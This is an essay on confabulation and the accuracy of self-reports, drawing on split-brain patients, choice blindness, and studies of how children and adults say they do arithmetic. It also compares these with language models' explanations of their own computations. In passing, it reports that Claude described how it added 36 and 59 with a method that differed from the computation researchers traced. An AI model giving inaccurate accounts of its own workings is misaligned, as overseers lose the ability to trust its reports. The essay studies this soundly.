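The patient in the 1977 study was P.S., a boy whose corpus callosum had been cut in surgery in January 1976. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known test of him in their book *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed him a chicken claw to the right of the dot and a snow scene to the left, then asked him to point to the pictures that went best with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel, both sensible choices. When they asked him why he had chosen these, he replied that the claw went with the chicken and that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed" (wording given in Hirstein's *Self-Deception and Confabulation*, 2000).

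The first half of this answer is true, but the second is false, because his left hand chose the shovel to go with the snow. The snow scene had gone to his right hemisphere, which could not speak. His left hemisphere had received the claw, and he could see both pictures he was pointing to. Given only that information, a dirty chicken shed is quite a good guess, but P.S. did not present it as a guess.

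He did the same in other tests. When the words "stand up" appeared on the left, he stood up, and when someone asked why, he said he needed to stretch. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study consciousness the way we do today*, a 2020 history of the field, records that the researchers turned to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance to explain such answers. On this view, P.S. found it stressful that his body had done something he had not decided to do, and giving a reason relieved the stress.

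Gazzaniga went further. He proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that produces explanations of a person's behaviour from whatever information reaches it. In Scientific American's *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998), he argues that it operates in everyone and looks for order even where there is none. His evidence includes a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20%, in random order. Healthy people try to work out the sequence, and so guess "top" about 80% of the time. They are then right in

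0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

or 68% of cases, although they would be right 80% of the time if they always guessed "top". When split-brain patients played the game with the right hemisphere, they came close to always choosing the more frequent position. With the left, they looked for a pattern.

Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth reported in 2005 that the right hemisphere also matched its guesses to the frequencies when the guessing game used faces, which that hemisphere processes well. This weakens the game as evidence for a left-hemisphere interpreter, because the search for patterns may depend on which hemisphere handles the material better.

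P.S. was also unusual in that his right hemisphere could read. When only that hemisphere received a question, he could spell out the answer by arranging Scrabble letters with his left hand. Asked this way what job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but he said aloud that he would be a draftsman. LeDoux and colleagues warn that his case shows what can exist in a right hemisphere, not what normally does. Most split-brain patients could not follow a written command such as "stand up" when it appeared on the left.

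P.S.'s right hemisphere could spell, so he could probably have spelled "snow" if the researchers had asked that hemisphere about the shovel. The missing information was declarative knowledge, an ordinary fact about a picture, held in the hemisphere that could not speak. The case therefore provides little evidence about skills that nobody can put into words, but it does show how readily a person can explain an action without knowing its cause.

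Split-brain patients do not always explain such actions. De Haan and colleagues describe another patient, Joe, whose left hand drew a cowboy hat after the word "Texas" appeared on the left. His spoken comments showed no insight into why he had drawn it. The published accounts of P.S. are mostly striking examples, with no record of how often he admitted that he did not know.

### How divided are the patients?

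The argument from P.S. depends on his left hemisphere having no information about the snow. Later work has made that assumption less safe for split-brain patients in general. *Split brain* (Pinto et al., 2017) reports extensive tests of two patients. They showed the standard inability to compare a picture on the left with one on the right, but they could report, aloud or with either hand, that something had appeared on the left. Jarrett (2017), summarising the study for the British Psychological Society, adds that much of the original evidence for two minds was descriptive rather than systematic.

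De Haan and colleagues, who include people from both sides of the dispute, accept that patients can detect and locate things anywhere in view. They suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they could not identify or name what was there. They give three possible explanations for the abilities that remain unified after surgery: information may cross through deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact, each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side, or patients may learn to cue themselves, such as with a small movement of the eyes or face.

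One patient learned to do this openly. The experimenters flashed a digit on the left, and he guessed aloud until he reached the right number, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. One hemisphere may have been informing the other, or he may have been a single person who knew the number and had trouble saying it.

Researchers still dispute whether the operation leaves one mind or two. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) hold that it appears to split consciousness, while Pinto and colleagues hold that it does not. The question about confabulation is narrower, because it concerns only what information P.S. could use when he answered. He could not name the words that LeDoux and colleagues flashed to his right hemisphere in 1977, which is good evidence that their identity did not reach his speech. Neither Gazzaniga's article nor Hirstein's mentions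 a similar check for the snow scene.

Partial information may even make confabulation more likely. Hirstein and his co-workers held up objects and asked two patients, AA and LB, to name them. Sometimes the object was on the patient's left, where only the right hemisphere received it, and sometimes it was behind the patient's head. They measured confabulation as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + "don't know" answers)

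so a patient who gave six wrong names and said "I don't know" four times would score 0.6. Both patients scored roughly twice as high when the right hemisphere could see the object. Hirstein suggests that it may send the left hemisphere a signal of confidence without the answer itself.

A simpler explanation is that, if patients can detect things on the left, they knew an object was in view and had some reason to guess, but when it was behind their heads, they knew they could not see it. Under either explanation, the result does not fit the idea that the left hemisphere receives nothing, and having no information seems to have made the patients more willing to say "I don't know".

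The newest study, *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025), supports the older findings. Bekir and colleagues tested three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, and all three showed the classic split-brain failures. A fourth patient, BT, had kept only about a centimetre of fibres at the back and showed none, although the researchers had expected him to fail everything except the visual tests. The group's brain scans also indicated that a small remnant is enough to integrate the hemispheres. Two patients who have both had "split-brain surgery" may therefore differ completely in what information reaches their left hemispheres.

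Bekir and colleagues report an explanation like P.S.'s from TJ. When she tried to copy patterns with coloured cubes using her right hand, she could not even arrange four cubes in a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then built most of the patterns quickly with her left hand, so her vision was good enough for the task. The researchers call this an anecdote, and she made only two attempts with her right hand.

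Small numbers weaken the other results too. NR, one of the patients with a complete cut, named three of the five objects placed in his left hand. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it is not significantly better than guessing at a 20% success rate. But that rate is right only if NR knew which five objects to choose from. If he did not, he would rarely have guessed even one correctly, and naming three suggests that a good deal of information from his left hand was available for speech.

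About a dozen patients have supplied much of the evidence in this field, according to Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*. Their responses can be hard to interpret, as one of Gazzaniga's favourite examples shows. He flashed "smile" to a patient's right hemisphere and "face" to the left, and the patient's right hand drew a smiling face. If each hemisphere controlled only the opposite hand, that hand should have drawn just a face. The two words may have been combined in the brain, or the right hemisphere may have helped to move the arm. In another test, a patient who had seen "bow" and "arrow" drew both, and Gazzaniga concluded that the hemispheres had taken turns controlling the pencil. With "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky above a scraper rather than a tall building.

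### People who lack a memory or a signal from the body

If explanations come from an interpreter that uses whatever information is available, people who lack other kinds of information should also confabulate. Hirstein compares split-brain patients with two other groups.

Some people with Korsakoff's syndrome, the memory disorder that many of the mirror-reading patients had, cannot remember the previous day. When asked what they did yesterday, they may describe a plausible day in detail. They may have made it up on the spot or taken it from a real but much older memory.

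In the other group, a stroke in the right hemisphere has paralysed the left arm, and the patient denies the paralysis for several days, which neurologists call anosognosia. She may say that she can use her arm perfectly well. If the doctor asks her to touch his nose and her arm doesn't move, she may blame her arthritis or say that she saw herself touch it. Hirstein attributes the denial to the stroke destroying the region that represents the left side of the body, so that the left hemisphere gets no signal about the arm.

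An experiment by Vilayanur Ramachandran suggests that these patients mean what they say. He offered them $10 for tying a shoe, which takes two hands, or $5 for screwing in a light bulb, which takes one. The patients who denied their paralysis chose the shoe every time and failed to tie it. Patients who knew they had the same paralysis chose the bulb.

A missing signal cannot be the whole explanation. Someone whose arm is numb from an anaesthetic also gets no signal, but soon realises that the arm does not move. The stroke patient can often see her arm, and the doctor can tell her that it does not move. Some of these patients also neglect everything on their left, which would make the arm harder to notice. Even so, something must stop her from using the remaining evidence.

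Amnesia raises the same problem. H.M. and E.P. had lost as much memory as many people with Korsakoff's syndrome, yet E.P. could not describe the object task at all and did not invent a description. Moscovitch, in *Confabulation*, argues that memory loss alone does not distort memories. He attributes distortion to the process of reconstructing the past, and distinguishes damage to that process from damage to storage. Hirstein similarly thinks that the interpreter accounts for the source of a false explanation but not for the patient's failure to notice that it is false. He proposes that the patient also cannot judge how plausible the explanation is. Confabulation seems to require both a gap in a person's information and a failure to recognise the gap.

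### Identical stockings and swapped photographs

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that healthy people also give reasons without knowing the causes. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have affected them, virtually all denied it.

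Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the processes behind their judgements and instead infer a likely reason from general ideas about cause and effect. In a related study, participants judged a job applicant and said how much various facts about her had influenced them. Other people, who only heard a description of the situation, guessed how much each fact would matter. Their guesses closely matched the participants' own reports, but for most of the judgements neither matched the real effects. If an outsider can produce the same explanation, the person explaining their own judgement may not be using any private knowledge.

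The stockings experiment is less convincing than it first appears. Ben Newell and David Shanks point out in a 2014 review that the shoppers probably examined the pairs from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each pair with her favourite so far, and switches if the new one seems no worse. She will tend to end up with a later pair, but her choice at each step depends on how good the stockings seem. When she says she chose them for their quality, she is reporting what she was thinking about. Position matters only because it sets the order, so the question about position fails the Information Criterion, one of the two criteria for verbal reports that Shanks proposed.

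She also could not have discovered the effect of position from her own choice. Nisbett and Wilson found it by comparing the choices of 52 people, half of whom would have chosen one of the two right-hand pairs even if position had no effect.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made a broader objection in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report information they are attending to during a task, or shortly afterwards. But people asked why they did something have to infer an answer if they never attended to the cause or have since forgotten it. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's results show the limits of that kind of question. The difference between these two kinds of report is important when people describe how they do arithmetic as they work.

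Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided some of these problems by asking straight after the choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for a reason. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

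People noticed the swap at the time on only 13% of these trials. The figure was no more than 26% even after counting everyone who said later that they had suspected something. They noticed no more often when the two faces were less alike. Most gave reasons as readily for the face they had rejected as for one they had chosen, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had chosen was not wearing any. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

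The earrings cannot have been his reason for choosing the other woman, so this answer is false in the same way as P.S.'s answer about the shed. Many of the other reasons are harder to judge. Someone who says "she looks kind" may have thought both women looked kind, and this may have influenced the choice. Others may have had no particular reason after a two-second look, and produced one because the experimenter asked. The detection rate measures only how many people missed the swap, so we cannot use it to work out how many of their reasons were false.

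### No access and unused access

These cases have different causes, although the false explanations sound alike. Suppose a customer asks a shop assistant why the shop closed early on Tuesday, and she says it must have been for stocktaking, when in fact the boiler had broken. Perhaps nobody told her, so she has no access to the cause. Or perhaps the manager emailed her about the boiler and she hasn't opened the email, so she has access but isn't using it. Her answer is the same in both cases, so her wording can't show which is true.

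The customer could find out by giving her a reason to check, for example by asking whether she has had any messages. If she then mentions the boiler, she had access all along. If she still cannot say, there may be no email, or she may have trouble opening it. Success is therefore more informative than failure. To show that she has no access, someone has to check that no message could have reached her.

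Split-brain patients are valuable because their surgery comes close to providing that check. When the cut is complete and the patient cannot name what appeared on the left, psychologists have good reason to think that its identity was unavailable to speech. A person with Korsakoff's syndrome may also have no memory of yesterday. A stroke patient who denies her paralysis has lost one source of information but seems not to use others.

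In choice blindness experiments, people had seen the face they preferred only seconds before they explained their choice. Some may have forgotten it, and others may have remembered it well enough to tell the two faces apart. An experimenter could check by putting both photographs back on the table and asking which one they had picked. Those who pointed to the right one would have had access to their choice but not used it when giving their reasons. The stockings are a third kind of case, because the shoppers knew where each pair was but not that its position had affected their choice.

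P.S.'s case shows that the left hemisphere can produce a fluent explanation when the cause is unavailable to it. It does not show that the left hemisphere ignores the cause when the corpus callosum is intact, or that everyone has a separate system for explaining their actions. The studies of healthy people show that false explanations can occur without brain damage, but they do not identify a special mechanism. People may explain their own actions with the same reasoning they use to explain other people's, as Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders suggests. A specialised interpreter would be more plausible if brain damage could remove a person's ability to explain their own actions but leave them able to explain why a neighbour had left early or a car would not start.

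The distinction also affects the comparison with language models. No connection was missing when Claude explained its sum, since later forward passes have access to results from earlier ones, though the term "split-brain", which some papers apply to models, suggests otherwise. Unless those results were in a form the later passes could not use, Claude was more like the assistant with an unopened email than like P.S.

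## Children's and adults' reports of how they do arithmetic

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, they could compare its reply with the computation they had traced. A psychologist who asks a child how she added 9 and 5 has no such record. Unless he saw her count on her fingers, he has only her answer, her explanation and the time she took. The time can help him infer her method, because different methods are slower on different sums.

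### How solution times test a report

Suppose the child starts from the larger number and counts up, so that for 9+5 she thinks "9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14". Psychologists call this the min strategy, because the number of counts equals the smaller, or minimum, of the two numbers. Her solution time should then be

time = a + b × smaller number

where b is the time for one count and a covers everything else, such as reading the sum and saying the answer. If she simply remembers that 9+5 is 14, which psychologists call retrieval, she does not count at all, and b should be close to zero.

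In 1972, Groen and Parkman measured b, the extra time people take for each additional unit in the smaller number, using sums no larger than 5+4. According to *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016), b was 410 milliseconds for first graders, a believable speed for silent counting, but only 20 milliseconds for adults. Groen and Parkman thought that nobody could count that fast and concluded that adults remember the answers.

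A child who counts at the first graders' speed of 410 milliseconds per count should take 1,230 milliseconds longer on 9+5 than on 9+2, because she has three more counts to make, while a child who remembers both answers should take about the same time on each. So if a child says "I counted up" but is as quick on 9+5 as on 9+2, her report is probably wrong.

Two sums are too few for this test, however, as the times of the 90 Geneva students whom Uittenhove and colleagues tested show:

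| Sum | Counts needed from 9 | Extra time over 9+2 for a child counting at 410 ms | Students' average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9+2 | 2 | 0 ms | 1,030 ms |
| 9+3 | 3 | 410 ms | 1,290 ms |
| 9+4 | 4 | 820 ms | 1,311 ms |
| 9+5 | 5 | 1,230 ms | 1,334 ms |
| 9+6 | 6 | 1,640 ms | 1,275 ms |

For totals above 10, the students mostly said that they had split one of the numbers, usually to make 10, as in turning 9+5 into 10+4. Their times fit these reports better than they fit counting, because splitting takes about the same number of steps whatever the smaller number is. The difference between 9+2 and 9+5 alone would suggest counting at about 100 milliseconds a step, but nearly all of that difference comes between 9+2 and 9+3, and 9+6 is quicker than 9+5.

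### Children who used five methods

For about 15 years, psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add by the min strategy, because their average times fitted the formula well. Robert Siegler found in 1987 that this was wrong, and summarised the evidence a year later in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988). He timed young children on simple sums and recorded how they said they had done each one.

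Averaged over all the trials, the times formed the usual straight line, but the children reported using the min strategy on only 36% of trials. They described five methods, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children used at least three.

A mixture of methods can produce the straight line because children choose different methods for different sums. They mostly remembered the answer when both numbers were small, and mostly counted from one when both were large. Remembering 2+1 is quick, but counting from one to solve 5+4 takes nine counts. The average time therefore rises with the smaller number even if few children count up from the larger one.

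Siegler then sorted the trials by the method the child reported using. Where children reported the min strategy, the formula accounted for 86% of the variation in their times, more than it did across all trials. For every other reported method, it accounted for less than 40%. If the children had named methods at random, each group of trials would have contained the same mixture of methods, and the formula would have fitted them all about equally well. The reports must therefore have contained information about what the children did.

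Later studies of slightly older children mostly agree. *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* found that the reports of 106 Dutch children were largely consistent with known patterns in speed and errors. In *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory* (2008), 59 second and third graders and the adults observing them agreed almost perfectly about how the children had added (0.948 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But observers can see fingers and moving lips, and they have much less evidence when a child sits quietly.

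Evidence of this kind supports the reports as a group, but individual reports can still be false. In a study by Siegler and Eric Jenkins, nine children aged four and five who did not yet know the min strategy solved seven sums a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of them discovered it. Some realised they had found a new and quicker way to add. Others said they had counted from one, their old method, although they had audibly started from the larger number.

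### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

A quick way to solve 18+5−5 is to notice that the fives cancel and say "18". Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, used problems like this to find out whether children can use a method before they can report it. The problems suit the question because second graders take much longer to calculate the answer than to see that the fives cancel.

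Siegler's *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (2006) describes the study's design and results. The researchers tested 39 German second graders and continued with the 31 who did not use the shortcut in the first session. These children came once a week for eight weeks. Immediately after answering each problem, they explained how they had solved it. In four of the sessions, one group saw 20 problems that the shortcut solves, while the other saw 10 of these and 10 that it does not solve, such as 18+5−3.

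Siegler and Stern classified children as calculating if they took at least eight seconds and seemed to add and subtract all the numbers. They classified children as using the shortcut if they answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said that they had not calculated. Siegler and Stern were most interested in children who answered just as fast, with no sign of calculating, but said that they had added and subtracted. They called this the unconscious shortcut.

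Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported it. Children who saw only suitable problems used the unconscious shortcut on 80% of the three trials just before their first report, compared with 9% of trials in the whole experiment. Most children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it, so they did not lack the words to describe it.

The children took an average of 12 seconds per trial on the three trials before their first unconscious shortcut, and under three seconds on the trial where they first used it. Part of this drop follows from the definition, since an answer had to come within four seconds to count as an unconscious shortcut. But if the children had only been getting faster at calculating, their earlier times should have been much closer to four seconds. The size of the drop is good evidence that they had changed their method.

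It is less clear that the children were unaware of the change. A child who thinks adults want to see proper adding may say "I added" while knowing that she did not. She might then admit to the shortcut after using it a few times without anyone objecting. The researchers could have tested this by telling some children beforehand that they were allowed to skip the calculation. If those children had reported the shortcut from the first time they used it, reluctance to admit it would have been a better explanation than unawareness.

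Siegler and a colleague, Araya, built a computer simulation of the children that explains the delay differently. It can report a method only when

number of uses × average time per use

exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10. Calculating takes 12 seconds, so the simulation can report it after one use. The shortcut takes 2.5 seconds, so the simulation must use it five times before it can report it. On this account, people have trouble reporting methods that are both new and fast. The researchers designed the simulation to reproduce these results, however, so its success does not show that children's reports depend on such a threshold.

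The simulation also suggests that the false reports may have been partly true. In it, the child uses the shortcut unconsciously when it interrupts a calculation she has only just begun. If she then says "I added", she is naming a method she started but did not finish. Claude's reply about 36+59 was also partly right.

### Instructions can change the method

Earlier work that Siegler cites suggests that asking children how they solved a problem does not change how they solve it. Adults may be more suggestible. In 2001 Kirk and Ashcraft gave adults different instructions about how people do arithmetic, some favouring remembering the answer and others favouring working it out. Both the adults' reports and their solution times shifted with the instructions.

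The solution times shifted along with the reports, so the instructions probably changed how people did the sums, or at least how long they took. If only the reports had shifted, the mismatch with the times would have shown that they were false. A report that fits the times may therefore be accurate for that experiment but a poor guide to what the person does when nobody asks.

One remedy is to time people first and ask about their methods later. Uittenhove and colleagues had their students solve all 81 sums from 1+1 to 9+9 six times without asking how they did it. A week later, the students solved each sum once more and described their method. But this design assumes that they used the same methods in both sessions.

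### Do adults remember that 3+2 is 5?

Most adults say they just know the answers to small sums. Michel Fayol, Catherine Thevenot and Pierre Barrouillet have argued that, for the smallest sums, these adults may be counting too fast to notice.

To test this, Uittenhove and colleagues selected the 51 students who said they remembered the answers to almost all sums with totals up to 10. For sums of two different numbers from 1 to 4, these students still took about 45 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in either number. When one number was larger than 4 and neither was 1, as in 2+6, their times did not rise with the total. For doubles such as 3+3, their times rose by only 8 milliseconds per unit of the total.

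The researchers suggest that adults run quickly through the number sequence, one step for each unit, and are aware only of the result. They propose a limit of four because people can hold only about four items in the focus of attention at once. On these very small sums, the third of students with the lowest working memory capacity slowed by 70 milliseconds per unit, while the third with the highest slowed by 29 milliseconds. A process with several steps could produce this difference, since a delay at each step adds up.

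In 2012, Fayol and Thevenot found that adults solved small additions and subtractions faster when they saw the plus or minus sign 150 milliseconds before the numbers. Seeing the sign early did not help with multiplication, which people mostly do from memory, or with adding doubles. The plus sign may have started a procedure before the numbers appeared.

If this is right, a student who says "I just knew it" about both sums is describing their method accurately for 3+6 but not for 3+2, and cannot tell the two cases apart.

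Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, argue that adults remember the answers to simple additions. They say that someone who counts through both numbers should take the same time on 1+4 and 2+3, because both add up to 5. But the 51 students were 48 milliseconds faster on 1+4.

They also doubt that the students used memory throughout the first session. By the time anyone asked about their methods, they had practised every sum six times, and they may have remembered answers that they had earlier worked out. A few slow trials are enough to produce a misleading average. If an adult remembers the answer on 95% of trials and counts like a first grader on the other 5%, the average rises by

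0.05 × 410 = 20.5 milliseconds per unit

although nobody ever counts quickly. Groen and Parkman had explained their own figure of 20 milliseconds in this way. At the same counting speed, it would take about 11% of trials to produce a rise of 45 milliseconds. Uittenhove and colleagues reply that occasional slow counting should also have affected sums such as 2+6, where they found no such rise.

Chen and Campbell say that memory alone could also make people slower to answer larger sums. In Campbell's 1995 model, similar arithmetic facts compete with one another, more strongly for larger totals. An extended version of the model closely predicted the times for the 12 very small sums, with a correlation of 0.96, but it did not predict the extra speed of answers to sums that include a 1.

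Their best evidence comes from practice experiments. Someone who gets faster at counting should get faster at every sum that uses it, but in several experiments, practising sums such as 4+3 did not speed up others such as 3+2. Campbell and Chen's *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition* reports a stricter test, in which people practised 4+3 and then solved 4+2 or 4+1, whose counting steps are all contained in 4+3. They were no faster on these sums either, whereas practice at counting through the alphabet does speed up new problems with letters.

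Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) reply in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* that Campbell's model predicts slower answers for larger totals across all small sums, but the students did not show this pattern for some of them. Chen and Campbell had found a steady rise in answer times up to a total of 8, and set aside totals of 9 and 10 because they thought people remember sums that make 10 especially well. Thevenot and Barrouillet found no sign of such an advantage in the students' times. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, also finds the case for memory inconclusive. A more recent brain-imaging study, *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, found that part of the parietal lobe responds more strongly to the size of very small sums as children get older. This would fit a counting procedure that gets faster with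 practice instead of being replaced by memory.

The dispute remains open because the lack of transfer is hard to explain if adults count, while remembering every answer doesn't easily explain the flat times for sums such as 2+6. Each student's quickest answers might help settle it. These should take about the same time for every sum if students usually remember and occasionally count slowly, but longer for larger sums if students always count quickly.

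### When can one trust a report?

"I counted up from 9" and "I just knew it" are different kinds of evidence. A child who counts up takes a series of steps, each lasting nearly half a second, and attends to every number as she reaches it. Ericsson and Simon thought people could report this kind of information accurately. "I just knew it" means only that the person noticed no steps, either because there were none or because they were too fast to notice.

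Reports are therefore most trustworthy when people describe slow steps, right after answering, in response to a question that does not favour any method. They are less trustworthy when the person has just changed methods, because several of Siegler's children went on describing the old one. Even under good conditions, researchers need a measure that does not depend on what the person says. They usually use solution times, but these do not reliably distinguish between two fast methods.

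In another check, *The Roles of the Central Executive and Visuospatial Storage in Mental Arithmetic* combined sums with a second task that required people to keep updating a sequence in memory. It concluded that counting depends especially heavily on the ability to control and update what one has in mind. To solve 9+4 by counting up from 9, a person has to track both the running total and the number of counts so far. If a distracting task disrupts someone's sums much more when they report counting than when they report remembering the answer, that supports their reports.

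In 2007 Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol proposed testing whether people still remember the original numbers after giving the answer, because a long calculation should make those numbers harder to recall. Metcalfe (2010) argued in a doctoral thesis that switching from arithmetic to a memory test could distort the results.

### What can replace solution time in a language model

Timing can't show which method a language model uses when it answers in a single token. Each forward pass runs through the same layers, so 9+5 takes as much computation as 9+2 whether the model counts, remembers or does something else. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens for more steps, but the token count measures only the steps it writes.

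Mistakes can provide some of the missing evidence, as they do with children. A child who works out 8×4 by adding fours may add one too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or make an addition error and get 33. But Siegler notes that children make the same kinds of mistake when they answer from memory, probably because they have memorised some of their earlier wrong answers. An error can therefore reflect how someone learned a problem rather than how they are solving it now. A model could similarly pick up people's typical mistakes from its training text.

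In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) studied mistakes made by the open model Llama 3 8B. If a model represents a number as a single quantity, like a position on a ruler, slight inaccuracies in the representation should tend to produce answers close to the right one, such as 831 or 834 instead of 833. If it represents each digit separately, it is more likely to get one digit wrong and give 823 or 633.

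The researchers gave Llama 5,000 additions of seven numbers each, with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. The researchers also asked Llama which of two numbers was larger when the numbers differed in a single digit. It was right 94% of the time when that digit was the ones and 92% when it was the hundreds. A model that compared the numbers as quantities should do much better at comparing 121 with 921 than 121 with 122.

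These errors are evidence against adding with a single, slightly imprecise quantity. They are less useful for telling whether a model adds the way children are taught at school or the way Claude appeared to when Lindsey and colleagues traced how it added 36 and 59. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, and so does combining a correct last digit with an estimate that is ten too low. Comparing sums that need a carry with sums that don't would help, because forgetting to carry makes answers too low, and only in sums that need a carry, whereas a poor estimate could make the answer to either kind of sum ten too high or too low.

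Changing a model's internal numbers provides more direct evidence. Levy and Geva found that they could read each digit of a number from Llama's representation as a position on a circle with ten places, much like Kantamneni and Tegmark's clock faces. They gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =", turned the tens digit halfway round its circle, which changes it by 5, and checked whether the answer became 325.

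The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on which digit Levy and Geva changed. In about half, it gave a close answer, typically with the changed digit off by one. Swapping in a random number would have produced the intended answer about 0.1% of the time. The digit representations therefore affect the answer, but the model rarely gave exactly the intended one, so it may also use other representations. Levy and Geva suggest that some information may also have moved to later tokens before the change.

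Levy and Geva did not ask Llama how it added, so their results cannot show whether it would describe its method correctly. To find out, researchers could adapt Siegler's approach by asking a model for its method after each of several thousand sums, grouping the sums by the method it reported, and comparing the errors in each group. If the model reported carrying a 1 on some sums and estimating on others, and the errors differed as expected for those methods, its reports would contain information about how it adds. If it described the school method every time, there would be no groups to compare, and the researchers would need interventions to check whether the description was true.

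## Letter arithmetic and the replacement of a taught method by practice

The dispute over how adults add 3 and 2 is hard to settle partly because they learned to do it as children, long before psychologists tested them. In letter arithmetic, psychologists can follow learning from the start. A person decides whether an equation such as A + 2 = C is true, where A + 2 means the letter two places after A. Hardly anyone has practised this, so the experimenters know that people begin by counting through the alphabet. They can then find out whether people still count after weeks of practice, and whether they still say they do.

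### Twelve sessions of A + 2 = C

Gordon Logan and Stuart Klapp trained eight people on 80 equations that combined ten letters from one half of the alphabet with the numbers 2 to 5. Each equation was either true or wrong by one letter. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) reports that each person saw every equation six times per session for 12 sessions.

People typically said that they counted one letter at a time, and at first their response times agreed with this. In the first session, each extra count added 486 milliseconds. By the twelfth, it added only 45, so A + 5 took about a seventh of a second longer than A + 2, down from almost a second and a half. People need about 115 milliseconds per letter just to recite the alphabet silently, so Logan and Klapp (1991) concluded in *Automatizing Alphabet Arithmetic* that the participants were no longer counting and were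 remembering the answers instead.

### From instructions to rules

John Anderson's theory of skill, which builds on earlier work by Paul Fitts, offers a different explanation. Its central idea is proceduralization, which *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) summarises as the gradual change of an explicit strategy into an automatic routine.

In letter arithmetic, a learner would start with a declarative instruction to begin at the given letter, move forward one letter for each unit of the number, and compare the result with the answer shown. To check C + 3 = F, she recalls the instruction, works out what it requires next, does it, and recalls the instruction again. With practice, she forms production rules, which link a condition directly to an action. One might be "if any steps remain, go to the next letter and subtract one from the steps remaining". Once the condition triggers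 the action by itself, she no longer needs to recall the instruction. She could even forget it and still do the task, much like the patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who could square numbers but not describe the procedure.

Another process, composition, merges neighbouring steps, so going from C to D and then D to E becomes a single step from C to E. If each round of merging halves the number of steps, four steps become two and then one. The rules also get faster with use.

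Logan doubts that composition happens in letter arithmetic. He writes that people switched from counting in ones to remembering the answers, without going through a stage of counting in twos and then in fours.

### A race between counting and memory

In Logan's theory, every encounter with a problem leaves its own memory trace. When the problem comes up again, counting and the retrieval of each trace start at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. Practice doesn't speed up counting or the retrieval of any single trace, but it adds traces, which makes it more likely that at least one will be retrieved quickly.

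In the simplest version of the theory, the average time is

time = 1 / (1/C + n/M)

where C is the average time for counting, M is the average time to retrieve one trace, and n is the number of traces. Suppose counting takes 2,000 milliseconds and retrieving a single trace takes 4,000, so that memory starts out slower.

| Traces stored | Average time | Share of trials on which counting finishes first |
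|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 ms | 100% |
| 2 | 1,000 ms | 50% |
| 8 | 400 ms | 20% |
| 18 | 200 ms | 10% |

Real learners improve more slowly than this. Logan describes their times with a power function,

time = a + b × N^(−c)

where N is the number of times they have seen the problem, a is the fastest time they could ever reach, b is the amount that practice can remove, and c is the rate of learning. For true equations with +2, the best-fitting values were a = 384, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. These give about 2,440 milliseconds at the first presentation and 910 at the 72nd. Each doubling of practice removes about a fifth of whatever can still be removed.

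Logan's theory explains why the extra time per letter shrinks with practice, because remembering that A + 5 is F need not take longer than remembering that A + 2 is C. On this account, practice replaces a method people can describe with memorised answers that they can also state. On Anderson's account, practice produces rules that people may be unable to put into words.

### Choosing one method at a time

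In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) agrees that people switch to memory but rejects the idea that calculation and memory race each other. He argues that a person can complete only one retrieval from memory at a time. Since each step of a calculation is itself a retrieval, the learner has to commit to calculating or remembering at the start of each trial. As the memory for a particular problem gets stronger, the learner starts to remember the answer instead of calculating it, so the switch happens at a different time for each problem.

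The two theories predict different response times when both methods are about equally fast. Suppose counting and remembering each take 2,000 milliseconds on average, with times that vary as in the simple formula above. If the two methods race, the average falls to 1,000 milliseconds, because the faster one gives the answer on every trial. If the person must choose one method at the outset, the average stays at 2,000.

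Rickard tested this with an invented operation, written #. To work out 4 # 17, people subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added that to 17 to get 31. By about the 60th time they saw each problem, they had completely switched to remembering the answer. The power function did not fit their times overall, but it did fit when he analysed the calculated and remembered trials separately. *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement* (Delaney, Reder and colleagues, 1998) likewise concludes that the power law holds within each strategy. Siegler drew the same lesson from children's addition, where averaging over several methods produced a misleadingly tidy line.

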